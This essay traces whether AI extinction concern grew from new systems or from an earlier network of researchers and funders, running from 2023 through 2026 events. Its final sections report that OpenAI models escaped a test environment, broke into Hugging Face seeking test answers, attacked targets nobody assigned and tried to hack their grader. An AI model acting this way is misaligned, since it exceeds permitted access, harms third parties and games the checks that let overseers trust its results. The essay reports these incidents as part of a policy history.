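Six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement about the risk of human extinction from AI. One explanation for the return of mass concern is that the new systems alarmed people. Another is that the network of 2016–2021 supplied the ideas, organisations and spokespeople.

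If the systems were responsible, concern should have grown soon after impressive releases, reached people with no ties to the network, and been mostly about what chatbots could do. If the network was responsible, the warnings should have come from people and organisations already worried before ChatGPT, and repeated their earlier arguments. Both could be true, with the systems explaining the timing of the concern and the network its content. The network can't explain the timing by itself, because nearly all of it was in place when OpenAI released GPT-3, an earlier language model, in 2020, and no comparable wave of public concern followed.

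### What changed in the news

For *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Igor Ryazanov, Carl Öhman and Johanna Björklund collected 5,846 articles that mentioned AI, from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites. The articles covered the six months before ChatGPT's release and the six months after. The monthly average rose from 132 to 842. Multiplying each average by the share of articles that contained language about danger gives the number of such articles:

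- Before: 132 × 37.7% ≈ 50 articles a month
- After: 842 × 44.8% ≈ 377 articles a month

About four-fifths of this increase would have happened even if the share had stayed the same, because there was much more news about AI.

Two people read 400 of the sentences containing such language, half from each period, to identify the danger each one described. One judged that AI was the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones. The other's figures were 31% and 67.5%. Much of the increase came from sentences about fraud and other abuse that text generators make easier. The share that described a vague threat, without explaining what AI might do, also roughly doubled.

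The stories about fraud fit the idea that the systems themselves caused alarm, and the vague threats could have come from either source. Ryazanov and colleagues did not claim that ChatGPT caused the changes. They found their articles through Google, which may favour recent pages and so exaggerate the growth.

### Two companies

By the time ChatGPT came out, the concern was already present inside the companies building advanced AI. In its charter of April 2018, OpenAI worried that the last stage of developing artificial general intelligence could become a race with no time for safety precautions. It promised to stop competing with a careful project that had compatible values, and start helping it, if that project came close to succeeding first. This would typically mean a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI also expected that concerns about safety and security would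 lead it to publish less of its research.

A company that saw AI as ordinary software would have had little reason to make the promise in OpenAI's charter. The charter came out four months before Dafoe's research agenda, which also raises concerns about races to develop AI. But OpenAI could decide for itself whether a rival was careful enough and close enough to building AGI, so it could easily avoid keeping the promise.

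Dario and Daniela Amodei founded Anthropic in 2021 with other former OpenAI staff. Jaan Tallinn led its first large funding round, which raised $124 million. Other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, the Future Perfect donor James McClave, and Eric Schmidt, who had chaired the American commission on AI.

Amodei (2026) describes Anthropic's founding in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He traces his work on AI's risks to 2016 and links to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. He wanted Anthropic to show that a company could build AI carefully and succeed, so that rivals would copy its methods to attract staff and customers. He calls this a "Race to the Top". His reasoning resembles Open Philanthropy's for funding OpenAI in 2017, which was that people inside a leading laboratory could influence what others did.

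Amodei admitted that the strategy works better for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. He was writing five years after Anthropic's founding, when the company was about to sell shares to the public, and he had an obvious interest in presenting its motives favorably. The list of early investors is stronger evidence of the company's origins.

### From the centres to companies and governments

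People also moved into AI companies and government. Miles Brundage left Bostrom's institute for OpenAI in 2018, and Allan Dafoe left for DeepMind in 2021. Jason Matheny went from CSET to the White House that year. His colleague Ben Buchanan also went there and later became its special adviser on AI. Helen Toner joined OpenAI's board in 2021 and voted to dismiss Sam Altman two years later. Paul Christiano became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. Holden Karnofsky and Joseph Carlsmith joined Anthropic in 2025.

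Open Philanthropy had hoped that CSET would train people for government posts. When ChatGPT made AI an urgent issue, officials who wanted advice from someone who had studied its dangers for years had few people to consult outside the network. These careers show that the network's members were in a position to give advice, but not how often anyone followed it.

### The statement of May 2023

Interest in existential risk rose most sharply in the spring of 2023, months after ChatGPT's release. OpenAI released GPT-4, a much more capable model, on 14 March. Eight days later, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training more powerful models. Eliezer Yudkowsky then argued in *Time* magazine for shutting down AI development.

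On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit founded in 2022, published the extinction statement, a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. David Krueger, who had co-written ARCHES, had proposed a one-sentence statement. Open Philanthropy had given the centre about $5 million the year before. Stuart Russell and Tallinn signed the statement, as did Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind.

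The network's part in the 2023 statement is therefore well documented. Like the 2015 open letter, the statement was mild enough about remedies that people who disagreed about policy could sign it together. But the 2015 letter did not mention extinction, so signing the 2023 statement is much better evidence that a person took that danger seriously.

### Hinton and Bengio

The best evidence that the systems themselves changed minds comes from two other signatories, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks. Hinton left Google in May 2023 so he could speak freely about the dangers. He said he had expected machines to become cleverer than people in 30 to 50 years or more, but no longer thought so. Recent language models had convinced him that digital minds might have a decisive advantage over people, because thousands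 of copies can share what any one of them learns. Bengio had also thought human-level AI was decades or more away, but now believed it might take only 5 to 20 years.

Neither man owed his reputation to effective altruism, and both had strong professional reasons to think well of neural networks. Their change of mind is what one would expect if the technology alone was enough to frighten people.

Hinton and Bengio had met the argument for existential risk from AI long before ChatGPT. Hinton discussed the subject with Bostrom at a meeting in London in 2015, and told him that political systems would use AI to terrorise people. Bengio signed the 2015 open letter and praised *Human Compatible* on its cover. Open Philanthropy gave Bengio's institute in Montreal $2.4 million for safety research in 2017, and Krueger took his doctorate there. When Hinton explained in 2023 why a machine might seek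 control, he used the argument about instrumental goals that Bostrom and Stephen Omohundro had developed. New systems seem to have persuaded both men that the danger was near, but people in the network had already explained it.

### The summit at Bletchley Park

The British government announced an international summit on AI safety in June 2023 and held it that November. The investor Ian Hogarth led a government taskforce on the most advanced systems. Bengio and Christiano sat on its advisory board, and Krueger helped plan its research. Three of the summit's four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk. The organisers said other international bodies were already dealing with bias and misinformation.

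The countries at the summit, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". By then, existential risk had also come up in the White House and the European Parliament, according to *Big bang, low bar*, an article about risk assessment. In 2021 Britain had promised to take the long-term risk seriously, but it held no such summit for two years. The earlier work shaped whom the government consulted and what it discussed, but it is hard to imagine the summit taking place in 2023 without ChatGPT.

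### Did extinction crowd out other harms?

The summit's focus revived the old complaint that talk of existential risk distracts people from harm AI is already doing. An academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, published three months before ChatGPT, said that the books by Tegmark and Bostrom told wonderful stories, which made their scenarios easy to discuss but didn't mean those scenarios posed the greatest risk. In June 2023 *Nature*'s editors urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday when AI was already causing problems.

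*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this complaint in three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. One group read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a catastrophic threat. Other groups read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated different dangers. ChatGPT had rewritten the texts from real news items in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the results.

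The table shows how much the catastrophic headlines changed people's ratings, compared with the control group. A dash means the paper gives no result for that study.

| Rating | February (3,000 Americans) | May (1,500 Americans, 1,500 Britons) | June (4,800 Americans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause existential harm (1–5) | **+0.28** | – | **+0.25** |
| AI's ability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | **+0.18** | – | +0.12 |
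| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm if it happens (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the results in bold are clearly distinguishable from chance after adjusting for the large number of hypotheses. The only sign of distraction, a fall of 0.42 in May, narrowly missed that standard and did not recur in June with a larger sample. Participants in every group also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

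These experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people indifferent to present harms. But critics were often complaining about the attention of institutions, which the experiments did not measure. A survey respondent can rate every danger highly, while parliaments have limited time and newspapers have limited reporters.

Events in 2023 only partly support those critics. The British summit gave more of its time to existential risk, but President Biden's executive order on AI, issued the same week, also covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. In August the Ford Foundation awarded the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, compared with a five-year grant of $570,000 in 2021. Foundations plan grants months ahead, so this rules out only an immediate loss of funding.

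Existential risk may not have held enough public attention to crowd out much else. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group, and those about jobs and children did best. Searches for "AI extinction" also stayed very low after the 2023 statement. Trippenbach and colleagues work for campaigning and advocacy organisations and want to mobilise people against AI's dangers, so they had no obvious reason to play down a message that worked.

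People do express concern when asked. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* reported that 73% of Americans were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival, though they worried much more about people using AI to harm others. The 73% figure is over twice the share who named AI unprompted as a likely cause of extinction in the Existential Risk Observatory's 2026 survey.

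### The open letter of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI said the models were taking a test of hacking skill and concluded that Hugging Face might have the answers, The Decoder reported in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

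The following week, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) linked the letter to the break-in, but the letter doesn't mention it. The signatories wrote instead that companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, after which progress could outrun people's ability to understand or control the results.

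The worry about automated research goes back to I. J. Good's intelligence explosion. The letter's other main point, that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone, is close to Dafoe's. Some of the signatories had worked on these problems for a decade. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and John Schulman had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with three others, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety work at Google, had co-written *The Off-Switch Game*. But they are a handful of well-known people among more than a thousand signatories, and their earlier work doesn't show where the others got their ideas.

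The signatories also disagreed about the remedy. The Decoder reported that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberately pacing AI would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but that he would rather have a plan than panic. The blogger thezvi, who supported the letter, noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that it did not spell out the existential threats, which let people sign without accepting any particular view of them.

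### From an option to a proposal

That September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies should slow the improvement of AI now, for two reasons. First, AI's growing ability to build its own successors had sped up progress since about the summer. Second, in the Hugging Face incident, a swarm of agents had attacked targets nobody had told them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their work.

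The attack on the grader resembles the reward tampering that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and Karnofsky had described in 2016. A break-in is alarming even without a theory of alignment, but the earlier work gave Amodei a reason to treat this one as more than a security failure at one company. He feared that a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, though he gave no calculation to support this.

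He also wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He couldn't see what anyone would have done with the extra time. He had worked on AI's risks since 2016, but he said the systems and incidents of 2026 were what persuaded him to slow down.

Altman agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and promised to let independent evaluators work inside OpenAI, as Amodei had proposed. Elon Musk also backed the call, but thought that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

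On 30 November Amodei published five principles for legislation. Democrats would take control of both houses of Congress in January, after years in which legislation had largely stalled (Stanton 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reported that his proposals include a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop its successor. Anthropic also said it had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

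Two members of Congress, Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders, want to ban superintelligent AI, an option that Cremer and Kemp had wanted the field to take more seriously. But Amodei called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build it first and everyone would lose its benefits.
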